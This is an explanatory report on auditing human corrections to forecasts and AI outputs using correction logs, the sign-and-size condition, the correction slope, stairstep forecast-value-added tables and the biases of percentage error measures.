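# Judging human oversight of AI by the size and direction of corrections

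## What a correction log records and what it is used to judge

A correction log records the changes people make to the output of an algorithm or AI system when they review it. Planners change sales forecasts, editors change machine translations, and engineers change code that a model wrote. Sometimes the law requires human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. Managers, auditors and regulators then want to know whether the oversight is any good, and the log is the obvious place to look because it costs little to collect, can cover every item, and doesn't require anyone to watch the reviewers work.

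### One forecast, changed once

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give an invented example in which forecasting software predicts sales of 600 units, a planner raises the figure to 650, and actual sales are 580.

The 600 is the baseline output, which is what the system produced before anyone changed it. The 650 is the final output, which is what the company used after human review. The correction is the change from the baseline to the final output. In this report, "correction" means any human change to a baseline, including one that makes things worse. Forecasters call this an "adjustment" or "override". This correction has a size of 50 units, about 8% of the baseline, and its direction is up.

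Value added is the quality of the final output minus the quality of the baseline, on a stated measure. If the measure is closeness to actual sales, the software's forecast was off by 20 units and the planner's by 70, so the planner's value added is −50. The needed correction, the true value minus the baseline, was −20, but the planner raised the forecast. This is called a wrong-sided correction, and it always adds to the error.

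Another quantity, the correction rate, is the share of baseline outputs that reviewers change, so it has to be calculated over many forecasts. In the four British-based companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, it ranged from about 8% at a retailer to 91% at a food manufacturer. Even a low rate can involve many corrections. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to get through every week, and each changed roughly 500 of them.

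For text and code, a common measure of a correction's size is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, often divided by length. Direction is harder to record because someone must first choose a property to track, such as how long or how cautious the text is. Changes to a label also need a chosen property, such as strictness.

### What the log has to hold

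Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, describes roughly the smallest record that can be used to score planners. Each row lists the item, week, statistical forecast, final forecast and actual sales. A company with 100 items and a year of weekly history has 5,200 rows, however many forecasts the planners changed. Software that adds a row only when someone changes a forecast omits the unchanged forecasts, which are the comparison group.

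A log that is meant to support judgments about reviewers, and not just about forecasts, needs a few more fields.

| Field | What an auditor loses without it |
|---|---|
| Baseline output | Size, direction and value added, all at once |
| Final output | The same |
| Who made the change, and when | Any comparison between reviewers, and any way to tell foresight from hindsight |
| Stated reason | The difference between news the system lacked and a tweak |
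| Time spent on the item | A check that the reviewer could have read it at all |
| Items left unchanged | The correction rate, and every missed error (an error in the baseline that survives review) |
| Outcome: actual sales, or a later verdict on the text, label or code | Value added, though size and direction survive |

The baseline is the most important field to keep, and many organisations lose it. Suppose the company in the example had kept only the final forecast of 650 and the outcome of 580. The forecast was 70 units too high. If the software had produced 600, the planner caused most of that error. If it had produced 700, the planner reduced the error from 120 units to 70. If it had produced 650, the planner left the error unchanged. The two numbers are consistent with all three cases, so nobody can tell whether to retrain the planner or repair the software.

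Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, found an incomplete correction log at the UK subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company. Logistics managers often discarded the software's automatic forecast and made their own, either by choosing a convenient stretch of sales history or by dragging the trend line across the screen with a mouse until it looked right. Everyone called the result the baseline, and colleagues could change it again at one of 17 monthly review meetings. The meetings alone took about 80 person-hours a month. The company had records of the changes made at this second stage, but managers had not kept the forecasts the software first generated.

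To score the first round, the researchers had to simulate the missing baselines by running a different forecasting package on 24 months of past demand for 136 of the 214 products in the company's sample. The median error was 14.8% of actual sales for the simulated automatic forecasts and 14.5% for the hand-made ones, so the manual work seems to have improved accuracy very little. Fildes and Goodwin think the short history may have made the software look less accurate than it was. The managers called the finished hand-made forecasts the "System forecasts".

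The same mistake is easy to make with AI drafts. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft open standard for work that people and AI agents do together, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) point out that a company's tools may save a human edit only as final text. In their example, an agent handling a refund case drafts a reply and proposes a credit. A reviewer rewords the reply, changes the amount and gives goodwill as the reason. An auditor who finds only the sent message cannot tell which words or which figure came from the reviewer. Under the proposed standard, the software would log the override as a separate event, with the difference between the two versions, the reason, and a content hash (a digital fingerprint that exposes later tampering).

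In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin reported in 2007, 69% of companies claimed to catalogue the reasons for their forecast adjustments, but none of the companies the two researchers observed did so effectively. Many of the recorded reasons were in unintelligible shorthand, and nobody had sorted them into searchable categories. Only 44% of the forecasters surveyed said they reviewed whether their changes had improved accuracy.

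Asking people for a reason also affects how often they make corrections. *Forecasting*, a book-length review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), describes an experiment by Goodwin in which requiring an explanation led forecasters to accept the statistical forecast more often, and accuracy improved. Two departments with identical planners could therefore have different correction rates because only one requires a reason.

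*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. This would be too much work for the retailer with 26,000 forecasts a week. But logging a row with no reason given for each unchanged item adds almost no work, and it is enough to let someone go back and check those items later.

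### Three parts of oversight quality

Even with a complete log, judging reviewers requires a standard, and "good oversight" covers several skills, some of which a reviewer may have while lacking others. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish error detection, which means spotting inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it, from the more demanding skill they call synergy. Synergy requires the overseer to intervene on wrong outputs while trusting sound ones, which they stress partly because overseers can introduce errors of their own.

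Oversight quality therefore includes catching errors and leaving correct outputs alone. For forecasts, refunds and paragraphs, it also includes making changes of the right size, because a reviewer can be right to change an output but change it too much or too little.

A small example shows how much the three can differ. Ten products each have a forecast of 100 units. Eight of the forecasts are exactly right, but the other two products sell 120 units each. Without corrections, the forecasts miss by 40 units in total. Three planners review the same ten forecasts.

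| Planner | What the planner does | Errors caught | Correct forecasts left alone | Correction rate | Total miss | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Raises both low forecasts to 120, nudges the other eight by 10 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 100% | 80 | −40 |
| Ben | Raises one low forecast to 120, overlooks the other | 1 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 10% | 20 | +20 |
| Carla | Raises both low forecasts to 170 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 20% | 100 | −60 |

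Ben misses half of the errors but is the only one who helps. Carla changes all the wrong forecasts and no others, yet she does the most damage. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with human review of AI-built software, proposes comparing the reviewer's correction rate with the system's error rate, on the ground that an operator who never overrides a system that makes errors is not reviewing. This is a fair way to catch an inattentive reviewer, but Carla would pass perfectly because both rates are 20% in her case.

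The ranking also depends on the measure. Suppose a forecast harms the company only when it is off by more than 15 units. The system's uncorrected forecasts include two such misses. After corrections, Ana has none, Ben has one and Carla still has two, so Ana is now the best of the three, even though she wasted effort on eight good forecasts.

The retailer's planners did badly when judged on accuracy. Their upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of those changes were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin then discovered that the planners were often estimating the stock level that demand would rarely exceed, rather than demand itself. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 to avoid running out. The researchers conceded that their accuracy measure was unfair to people who were not trying to predict actual demand. But they also criticised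 the planners for never defining the quantity they were estimating or analysing whether the shelves ended up over- or under-stocked.

### Prediction or mere activity

Anyone who has the outcomes can compute value added directly. But outcomes come late or for only a few items, while the log contains corrections from the first day. Judging oversight therefore depends on knowing which features of a log predict value added and which only record activity.

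Frequent corrections may show only that reviewers want to be seen working. Fildes and Goodwin watched forecasters make tiny changes that seemed meant to show they were still doing their job. A consultant told them that review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early and approve later ones with little discussion, because everyone is tired and feels the meeting has already justified itself. That is only an anecdote, but *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) lists a similar motive for adjusting, which is to signal that a manager has looked. Gilliland describes how salespeople at the mattress company Tempur-Pedic had to adjust every statistical forecast, so a log of their work would have shown a correction rate of 100%. Eric Wilson, who oversaw the process, dropped the requirement and challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner"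 instead, and frivolous changes declined.

Business forecasters studied this question early because they had a log of corrections and, a few weeks later, the actual results. Feddersen's history of the field studies includes a series of papers by Mathews and Diamantopoulos, from 1986 to 1992, on a UK healthcare company. Managers' revisions improved accuracy overall but tended to be optimistic, and large changes helped more often than small ones. The managers were also good at choosing which forecasts to revise, a finding that required data on the forecasts they left unchanged. *Judgemental revision of sales forecasts* (1989), which covers six quarterly rounds of forecasting, generally supports the practice but notes that its effectiveness varied.

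Gilliland proposed forecast value added in 2002 as a way to score each step of a forecasting process, and Petropoulos and colleagues report general agreement since then that companies should track and review overrides. *Effect Of Override Size On Forecast Value Add*, a research summary from MIT, examines whether the size and direction of an override matter, in the hope that planners could ignore small changes and flag those likely to destroy value. Baker (2021), in *Maximizing Forecast Value Added through Machine Learning and "Nudges"*, presents a model that predicts value added from an override's characteristics. The data have also grown, with Fildes and Goodwin drawing on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies.

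Reviewers of AI drafts, labels and code produce the same kind of log, but usually there is no later result, like a sales figure, to show whether the corrected version was better than the original. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies collect this evidence themselves. For each output in a sample of AI-generated research work, they would record whether a person reviewed it, what defects it had, and whether those defects were found during review, after review, or in production.

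The research base is still thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise software agents, finds that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies that use proxy measures and mostly artificial checking tasks. Proposals for practice are ahead of the research. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations verify correction rates, reasons and review time before they accept that human oversight is real. It also cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends qualitative case reviews alongside the numbers.

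The reviewer in the log no longer has to be human. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a large language model adjusts forecasts and must attach evidence to each change. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes another automated adjuster and reports failures that are familiar from human forecast reviews. Some of its changes went in the wrong direction, and others moved a forecast that was already close to the truth.

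## When a correction brings an output closer to the truth

A correction makes a number less accurate only if it moves the number in the wrong direction, or in the right direction by more than twice the original error. The second is a particular risk for a forecast that was already close to the truth, because even a small correction can be more than twice its error.

### The sign-and-size condition

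Write d for the correction and e for the needed correction, counting upward moves as positive and downward ones as negative. Before the correction the output is off by |e|. Afterwards it is off by |e − d|, so the correction helps when

|e − d| < |e|

Neither side of |e − d| < |e| can be negative, so squaring both keeps the inequality true and gives e² − 2de + d² < e², or d² < 2de. If d is positive, dividing by d gives d < 2e, so e must be positive too. If d is negative, dividing by d reverses the inequality and gives d > 2e, so e must be negative too. Absolute error therefore falls only if d has the same sign as e and is less than twice its size. If d is exactly 2e, the output ends up as far from the truth as it started, but on the other side.

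SAS's *Don't fine tune your forecast!* (2015) gives an example of a planner who overcorrects. The forecast is 100, the planner raises it to 110, and the actual figure is 104. The planner was right to raise the forecast, but it was only 4 units too low, so any increase above 8 would increase the error. Those numbers are used for product A in the invented example below, where software forecasts 100 units for each of five products and a planner changes all five.

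| Product | Final | Actual | Correction (d) | Needed (e) | Error before | Error after | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 104 | +10 | +4 | 4 | 6 | Too large and harmful |
| B | 120 | 95 | +20 | −5 | 5 | 25 | Wrong-sided |
| C | 90 | 80 | −10 | −20 | 20 | 10 | Too small |
| D | 70 | 75 | −30 | −25 | 25 | 5 | Too large but helpful |
| E | 105 | 103 | +5 | +3 | 3 | 2 | Too large but helpful |

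The planner's corrections modestly reduce total absolute error, from 57 to 48. Error falls from 45 to 15 on the two forecasts the planner lowered, but rises from 12 to 33 on the three it raised. This planner is good at spotting forecasts that are too high and should probably leave the others unchanged.

In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, sorted real forecasts into these four cases. Four prominent forecasting groups had supplied both their economic models' unadjusted forecasts and the adjusted forecasts they published. McNees divided each adjustment by the model's error (d/e). A perfect adjustment scores 1, one in the wrong direction scores below 0, and any adjustment scoring between 0 and 2 reduces the error. Of 841 forecasts for one quarter ahead, 26% were adjusted in the wrong direction, 46% were adjusted too little, 17% were adjusted too much but still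 improved, and 11% were adjusted so much that the error increased.

The forecasters' adjustments helped 63% of the time. McNees also labels 54% of the adjustments "too aggressive", but nearly half of those went in the wrong direction. Telling forecasters to make those adjustments smaller would have reduced the harm without correcting the direction.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, use the same ratio and add a category called a "big loss" for ratios below −1 or above 3, where the correction more than doubles the error. Product B, at −4, is a big loss. They note that the ratio is undefined when the baseline was exactly right, and that it treats upward and downward corrections alike. The ratio also ignores the stakes. Product A has a poor ratio of 2.5, but the correction added only 2 units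 of error.

### Size limits the stakes

A correction cannot change the absolute error by more than its own size, because moving a number by 10 units changes its distance from any other number by at most 10. A correction that is too small reduces the error by its full size, as with product C, where the planner moved the forecast by 10 and removed 10 units of error. A correction in the wrong direction increases the error by its full size, as with product B. The gain from a correction that is too large falls between these two and equals 2|e| − |d|. For product D that is 50 − 30, so a move of 30 removed 20 units of error.

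An auditor can use this limit before any outcomes arrive. If a planner has made 400 corrections of one unit each, they can have added or removed at most 400 units of error, and it may not be worth finding out which. But the auditor can't tell from size whether the planner helped. In the example, the two largest corrections, B and D, are the worst and the best of the five.

SAS makes a similar case against small adjustments. They rarely overshoot, so they help whenever the direction is right, but a company is unlikely to change its plans because a forecast moved by 1%. Percentages can mislead. Changing a forecast from 100 to 101 when the actual figure is 102 cuts the error in half, but moves the forecast by only one unit. Changing 1,256,315 to 1,250,000 is a correction of only 0.5%, but it moves the forecast by more than 6,300 units. A minimum size for corrections is therefore most useful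 when set in units or money.

It also applies only to absolute error. If a baseline is off by 25 and a reviewer moves it one unit closer, the squared error falls by 49, from 625 to 576. When large errors do far more harm than small ones, a small correction to a very inaccurate output can help more than its size suggests.

### Squared error and the correction slope

The gain in squared error from one correction is

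e² − (e − d)² = 2de − d²

The first part is positive when the correction goes in the right direction, and it grows with the size of the original error. The second part reduces the gain for any change, whatever its direction. For a single correction, the gain is positive under the same condition as before. In the example, the five gains are −20, −600, +300, +600 and +5. They add up to 285, so total squared error falls from 1,075 to 790.

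*JudgeCast*, the automated adjuster, includes a test of this kind. Once the real values are known, the software stores an adjustment as experience for later forecasts only if it reduced the squared error. The developers warn that passing this test doesn't establish that the reasoning behind the adjustment was right. People can also move a number in the right direction for a bad reason.

Adding up the gains over many corrections gives 2Σde − Σd², where Σ means the sum over all of them. This is positive only when

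b = Σde / Σd² > ½

The correction slope, b, is the average needed correction per unit of correction made. It is also the slope of a regression line through the origin, with the corrections made on the horizontal axis and the needed corrections on the vertical. For the five products, b is 905 divided by 1,525, or about 0.59, so the forecasts needed to move about 0.59 units for every unit the planner moved them.

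| Correction slope | What it means for squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | The corrections go the wrong way on balance |
| 0 | The corrections have no relation to what was needed, and do harm |
| Between 0 and ½ | The reviewer has some real information but overdoes it so badly that the corrections do harm |
| Between ½ and 1 | The corrections help, but smaller ones would help more |
| 1 | The corrections are the right size on average |
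| Above 1 | The corrections help, but larger ones would help more |

The third row shows a case that is easy to miss, in which a reviewer knows something useful but still makes the outputs worse. Accepting the corrections then harms the outputs, but ignoring the reviewer wastes the information.

Suppose someone multiplies every correction by the same number k. The total gain becomes 2kΣde − k²Σd², which is largest at k = b. Multiplying the planner's corrections by 0.59 would have reduced the squared error to about 538, compared with 790 for the original corrections. The shrunken forecast is a weighted average, with 59% of the weight on the planner's figure and 41% on the software's. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), a regression of this form, with no constant and with weights that must sum to one, gives the same "optimal" weights that Bates and Granger proposed in 1969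 for combining two forecasts. The planner could not have known the 0.59 in advance, and whether a slope from last year's log can safely shrink this year's corrections is a question for an audit.

### How far to trust one slope

This planner's upward and downward corrections have very different slopes, and the overall slope describes neither. The slope is about −0.09 for the upward corrections, which had almost no relation to what was needed, and 0.95 for the downward ones, which is nearly ideal. Rejecting the upward corrections and accepting the downward ones unchanged would have cut the squared error to 175 and the absolute error to 27, which is much better than shrinking every correction by the same amount.

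Large corrections also dominate the calculation, because each one counts in proportion to its square. Product D alone accounts for 900 of the 1,525 in the denominator. Without it, the slope drops to 0.25, and the planner's corrections do harm overall instead of helping. Five forecasts are too few to judge a real planner, but a few products with huge sales volumes can have the same effect in a log of thousands. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) dealt with this in their regressions on company forecasts by dividing each product's figures by the standard deviation of its sales (a measure of how much they vary) and removing extreme observations.

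A slope above one half guarantees an improvement only in squared error. Suppose one correction reduces an error from 20 to 15 and another introduces an error of 8 into a forecast that was perfect. Total squared error falls by 111 and the slope is 1.12, but total absolute error rises by 3. An organisation that cares about absolute error should compute it directly and use the slope to diagnose what went wrong.

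A reviewer can also get a respectable slope just by noticing that the system runs high. The software in the example forecast 8.6 units too high on average. Cutting every forecast by 8.6 would have reduced squared error to about 705, below the planner's 790, though the planner still does better on absolute error (48 to 55.6). Adding a constant to the regression helps separate the effect of this bias from knowledge of particular items. In the example, it lowers the slope only slightly, to 0.57.

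The break-even rule can also be written in terms of correlation. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the relative size of a set of revisions as their root mean square divided by that of the original errors. It measures how closely the revisions line up with those errors using a correlation calculated without subtracting the averages. Revisions reduce squared error only if this correlation is more than half their relative size. The two rules are equivalent because the correlation divided by the relative size is the correction slope. This version makes it easier to see that a reviewer who makes corrections twice as large needs twice the correlation to break even. The planner's corrections had a relative size of 1.19, so they needed a correlation of 0.60 to break even. Their correlation was 0.71, so they reduced squared error.

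Chen and colleagues applied the rule to changes between versions of models that predict stock returns, with no human editor involved. They replaced the version trained only on data from before the forecast year with versions trained on later data, which gave the replacements information that would not have been available when the forecast was made. For the US market, the forecasts changed by an average of 27% of the original error, so the changes needed a correlation of about 0.137 to be improvements. The average correlation was −0.014, and only 12% of the 60 comparisons showed an improvement. Extra information evidently doesn't guarantee that the resulting changes will improve a forecast.

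### What an editor with no information would score

The share of corrections expected to help by chance is below 50% and depends on the size of the corrections. Many audits count how often corrections helped but use 50% as the chance rate.

If the baseline's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, an editor who knows nothing about them will correct in the wrong direction half the time, whichever direction they pick. Some of the other corrections will overshoot so far that they make the output worse. A correction of size d helps only if the needed correction is in the same direction and larger than d/2, and the normal distribution gives the probability of that. The table lists correction sizes in standard deviations of the baseline's errors, so if the standard deviation is 20 units, the rows stand for corrections of 4, 20 and 40 units.

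| Size of correction | Helps | Wrong-sided | Right direction but harmful | Rise in average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 31% | 50% | 19% | 46% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% | 34% | 153% |

A tiny correction almost never overshoots, so whether it helps depends almost entirely on its direction. An editor who guesses gets the direction right half of the time, so a hit rate near 50% on small corrections is what guessing would produce. At the usual 95% confidence level, it would take about 600 corrections of 0.2 standard deviations to distinguish a true hit rate of 50% from the 46% expected from guessing, and even then the gains would be trivial.

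A 50% hit rate on corrections of two standard deviations would be about three times what guessing would achieve. An auditor who pools corrections of all sizes and compares the overall hit rate with 50% could dismiss a reviewer who has real information and makes large corrections.

In McNees's figures, adjustments improved 62% of the one-quarter-ahead forecasts, which is better than an uninformed editor could do with corrections of any size. For real imports they improved only 36%, which McNees marks as significantly different from 50%. An uninformed editor making corrections of 0.7 standard deviations would also improve about 36%, so the forecasters may simply have known nothing useful about imports. McNees notes that few reliable data on imports were available when they made their forecasts.

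The share of corrections in the wrong direction is in some ways a cleaner test of information, because corrections made without any information would go the wrong way 50% of the time, whatever their size. McNees's forecasters did well on this test, with 26%. Fildes and colleagues found that small upward changes at three manufacturers went in the right direction only 55% of the time.

Both tests depend on the baseline being unbiased. If the system's outputs are too low by half a standard deviation on average, an editor who raises every output by 0.2 standard deviations will move about 66% of them closer to the truth without looking at any of them.

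### Regressions on economists' forecasts

McNees also estimated the correction slope by regressing each model's error on the forecaster's adjustment, for 71 combinations of forecaster and economic variable. At the one-quarter horizon, adjustment lowered the root mean squared error in 54 of them, which is equivalent to a slope above one half. But a clear majority of the slopes were below 1, so these economists were mostly right to adjust their models but most often adjusted them too much. McNees counted 32 slopes distinguishably below 1 and 13 above, at a very lenient 50% confidence level, and reports that the imbalance was even more marked at 90%. The conclusion also held with a constant in the regression.

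Economists call a forecast efficient if nothing the forecaster knew at the time could have predicted its error. Forecasters know their own corrections, so an efficient forecaster's remaining errors should have no relation to them. This requires a slope of 1, because the sum of each correction times its remaining error is Σd(e − d) = (b − 1)Σd², which is zero only when b is 1.

Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, tests efficiency more broadly, using forecasts of US economic growth that economists gave to Bloomberg between 2000 and 2022. The economists forecast growth for the quarter that has just ended, before the government publishes each of its first three estimates. For each economist, Pedersen regresses the forecast error on the forecast itself and on two predictions anyone could have looked up or calculated, one from a survey of professional forecasters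 and one from a simple model based on past growth. An economist passes the test if the errors average zero and are unrelated to any of these three predictions.

Among economists who forecast the first estimate in at least a tenth of the quarters, 74% passed a test for bias but only 47% passed the full efficiency test. For the third estimate, among those who had forecast at least half of the quarters, the figures were 33% and 17%. Some of the occasional forecasters may have passed only because they made too few forecasts for the tests to detect faults, so the lower pass rates do not necessarily mean that the regular forecasters were worse.

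Pedersen then tests whether the economists' judgment made their forecasts more accurate, and finds that it mostly did not. Only 19% of them beat the baseline on the first estimate, 12% on the second and 24% on the third. About a tenth of an economist's departure from the baseline on the first estimate carried over to the next quarter, which suggests that their judgment reflected habit as well as news.

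The two studies use very different baselines, so these results may not contradict McNees. Pedersen could not see the economists' models, so the study uses the median of all the Bloomberg forecasts as a common baseline and treats any departure from it as judgment. That median already contains everyone's judgment, and combining many forecasts tends to cancel out individual mistakes. An economist could therefore improve greatly on a model's output and still be less accurate than the median. Pedersen acknowledges the problem and suggests that an unusually accurate baseline may explain the contrast with McNees.

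## Scoring the human step against the output it changed

Pedersen had no record of what the economists' models produced, but a company can save its forecasts each time someone changes them. An analyst can then calculate forecast value added (FVA), which Gilliland defines as the change in a performance measure due to one step or participant in the process.

### The stairstep table

An analyst saves the forecast after every stage. When the real figures arrive, the analyst scores every version and a naive forecast against them, using the same error measure. The naive forecast usually repeats the last period's sales. Gilliland compares it to a placebo. It takes almost no effort to produce, and the analyst can rebuild it from the sales history even if nobody saved it. The value added by each stage is the previous stage's error minus its own.

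In the invented month below, software forecasts sales of four products, a planner changes the first two forecasts, and a sales meeting then changes the other two.

| Product | Naive | Software | Planner | Meeting | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 120 | 140 | 180 | 180 | 200 |
| Soap | 70 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Razors | 80 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| Toothpaste | 120 | 120 | 120 | 130 | 100 |

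Adding up the misses gives a stairstep table, with one row per stage.

| Stage | Total miss, in units | Value added over the previous stage | Value added over naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 140 | | |
| Software | 100 | +40 | +40 |
| Planner | 80 | +20 | +60 |
| Meeting | 100 | −20 | +40 |

The final forecasts miss by exactly as much as the software's, because the planner removed 20 units of error and the meeting added 20 back. A company that saved only the software's forecasts and the final ones would conclude that its people made no difference.

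The planner's score also depends on how good the software is. If the company buys better software that misses by 75 units and the planner's final forecasts stay the same, the planner's value added falls from +20 to −5. This dependence is one reason to keep the naive row. If a naive forecast had missed by only 70 units, the planner's +20 would have only partly made up for bad software, and the company could have done better by using the naive forecast alone.

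Averages can hide large differences between products, even in a complete table. At the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, software improved on the naive forecast by 5 percentage points, and human overrides then lost 2 of those points. According to Gilliland, the company's analysts also plotted the value added for each product and found many for which the software did considerably worse than the naive forecast. A reviewer has the most to fix in the forecasts for those products.

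A naive forecast that beats the whole process isn't necessarily a good replacement for it. Gilliland gives the example of a product that sells 1,000 units one week and 100 the next. If each forecast repeated the previous week's sales, the supply chain would gear up and then down again, so a moving average may be a better fallback.

### Why percentage error makes upward corrections look worse

Many companies score forecasts by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides the size of each miss by actual sales and averages the results. On this measure, the four stages in the example score 30%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The planner now appears to have made the forecasts worse, and the final forecasts are no better than naive ones.

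The planner raised two forecasts. Raising the shampoo forecast removed 40 units of error, or 20% of shampoo sales. Raising the soap forecast added 20 units of error, or 40% of soap sales. The second correction therefore counts twice as much as the first, although it changed the error by half as many units.

Percentage error divides the size of the miss by actual sales, so forecasting 100 when 50 are sold gives an error of 100%, while forecasting 50 when 100 are sold gives an error of 50%. Upward corrections tend to fail when sales are low, which inflates the error, and succeed when sales are high, which shrinks the improvement. The opposite holds for downward corrections, so the measure exaggerates their improvements and understates their failures.

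A planner could exploit mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) by cutting forecasts, which can improve the score even as the average miss grows. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, repeat an example from Kolassa and Schutz in which sales are equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 50 units. A constant forecast of 30 minimises the average miss. Cutting every forecast from 30 to 22 would lower MAPE from about 44% to 38% but raise the average miss from 10 units to 11.6.

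Davydenko and Fildes propose a relative measure that never divides by sales. For each product, they divide the mean absolute error (MAE) of the final forecasts by the MAE of the software's forecasts. They call this ratio r, so an r of 0.8 means that corrections cut the average miss by 20%. They then combine the ratios across products:

AvgRelMAE = (∏ rᵢ^nᵢ)^(1/Σnᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of forecasts scored for product i, and ∏ means the terms are multiplied together. The result is a weighted geometric mean, and a value below 1 means the corrections helped on average. An ordinary average would be biased against the reviewer. If corrections halve the error on one product and double it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests a 25% increase in error, while their geometric mean is 1, which indicates no change on average.

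The two researchers tested the measures on 6,882 monthly forecasts from a European maker of household and personal care products. Staff had changed 69% of the forecasts, usually upwards. The table covers only the changed forecasts and gives the error before and after the change.

| Measure | Upward corrections | Downward corrections | All corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error | 39% → 62% | 70% → 45% | 48% → 57% |
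| Median percentage error | 25% → 21% | 24% → 17% | 25% → 20% |
| AvgRelMAE | 1 → 0.96 | 1 → 0.71 | 1 → 0.90 |

An auditor using the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) would have told this company to stop its staff from raising forecasts. Those changes helped slightly by the relative measure. The median also improved, but it barely reflects the worst half of the errors, where most of the damage may be. Downward corrections still did much better than upward ones on the relative measure, so MAPE exaggerated the gap but didn't create it. Fildes and Goodwin also used an average percentage error for the retailer's upward changes, so their figures may overstate the harm. Their finding that most of those changes were too large or in the wrong direction doesn't depend on the measure.

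AvgRelMAE can also mislead, because it gives every product equal weight regardless of sales. Suppose the misses in the invented example were averages over a year. The planner cut the shampoo error to a third and tripled the soap error, so the geometric mean of the two ratios is exactly 1. The same two corrections therefore removed 20 units of error, raised the average percentage error by 5 points and left the relative error unchanged. Equal weighting is reasonable for judging how well the planner understands each product, but it is a poor guide to what the errors cost when shampoo sells four times as much as soap. A company should choose the measure before it sees the scores, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one.

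### How long a run of good months has to be

In a comment under the blog post *First, do no harm*, a reader complained that managers wanted to judge a demand planner on a single month of a 24-month plan. Gilliland replied that one month's result could be entirely due to chance and that even three or six good months in a row would not justify a firm conclusion. Eleven or twelve good months out of twelve would be much stronger evidence.

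A planner can have several good months in a row by chance. If a planner's monthly value added is as likely to be positive as negative, the chance of three positive months in a row is 1 in 8, so about five planners in a department of 40 would have such a run. The chance of six in a row is 1 in 64, which sounds convincing for one planner but is unremarkable for the best of 40. The chance of at least eleven good months out of twelve is about 1 in 315.

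These odds assume that each month is an independent test, which often isn't true. A planner who raises every forecast will add value throughout a boom, so six good months may be one piece of luck. Scoring thousands of products doesn't solve this if they all benefited from the same hot summer. Counting good months also ignores the size of the gains and losses, and one disastrous month can outweigh eleven small gains. This is why SAS's *Forecast Value Added Q&A (Part 3)* (2013) gives no fixed minimum period and says that the time needed depends on how large and consistent the differences are.

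### Better accuracy may earn nothing

Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, argues that forecast value added measures the wrong thing, because a more accurate forecast is worth money only if it leads to a better decision. A department with positive value added may therefore still cost the company more than it brings in. Doherty is Head of Communication at Lokad, which has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells supply chain optimisation and advocates fully automating forecasts and orders.

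The argument is still a good one. Lokad's *Show me the money* (2024) describes software that forecasts sales of 50 units and a review meeting that raises the forecast to 55, which turns out to be more accurate. If the product comes in boxes of 50 and a second box wouldn't pay for itself, the company orders one box either way, so it gains nothing from the meeting it paid for.

Suppose the supplier of the four invented products sells only in cases of 100 and the company rounds up. The company then orders the same amount of each product whichever forecast it uses, including the naive one, so it gains nothing from the 60 units of error that the software and the planner removed. Now suppose the cases hold 20 units, each lost sale costs $5 and each leftover unit costs $1. The planner's shampoo correction saves 40 sales, worth $200, and the soap correction leaves 20 extra units on the shelf, at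 a cost of $20, so the planner has made the company $180 despite looking harmful on MAPE.

An analyst can therefore build the same stairstep table in money, by running each saved forecast through the company's ordering rule and calculating the cost of the result. Lokad itself says that a changed forecast adds value if it improves on the decision the company would have made by default. That also compares a human step with the output it changed, so the criticism supports using a different measure but gives no reason to stop saving and scoring each version.

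Doherty's other main objection is that FVA cannot confirm the reasoning behind an override. The marketing department might count on a new slogan to raise sales, and sales might rise for a different reason. Doherty concludes that overrides are only "lucky/unlucky tweaks", however long the company collects data. This goes too far, because luck becomes a poor explanation if a planner's corrections keep reducing error for years and across different market conditions, even if the planner's stated reasons are wrong. The reasons matter more when conditions change and the company must decide whether to keep trusting the planner.

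The editors of Foresight, the journal that ran the article, published five replies alongside it:

- Jeff Baker, "FVA: The Gold Standard for Collaborative Forecasting"
- Stefan de Kok, "Using FVA the Right Way"
- Igor Gusakov, "Apologia pro Forecast Value Added"
- Marina Sologubova, "FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable"
- Nicolas Vandeput, "How to Properly Leverage FVA"

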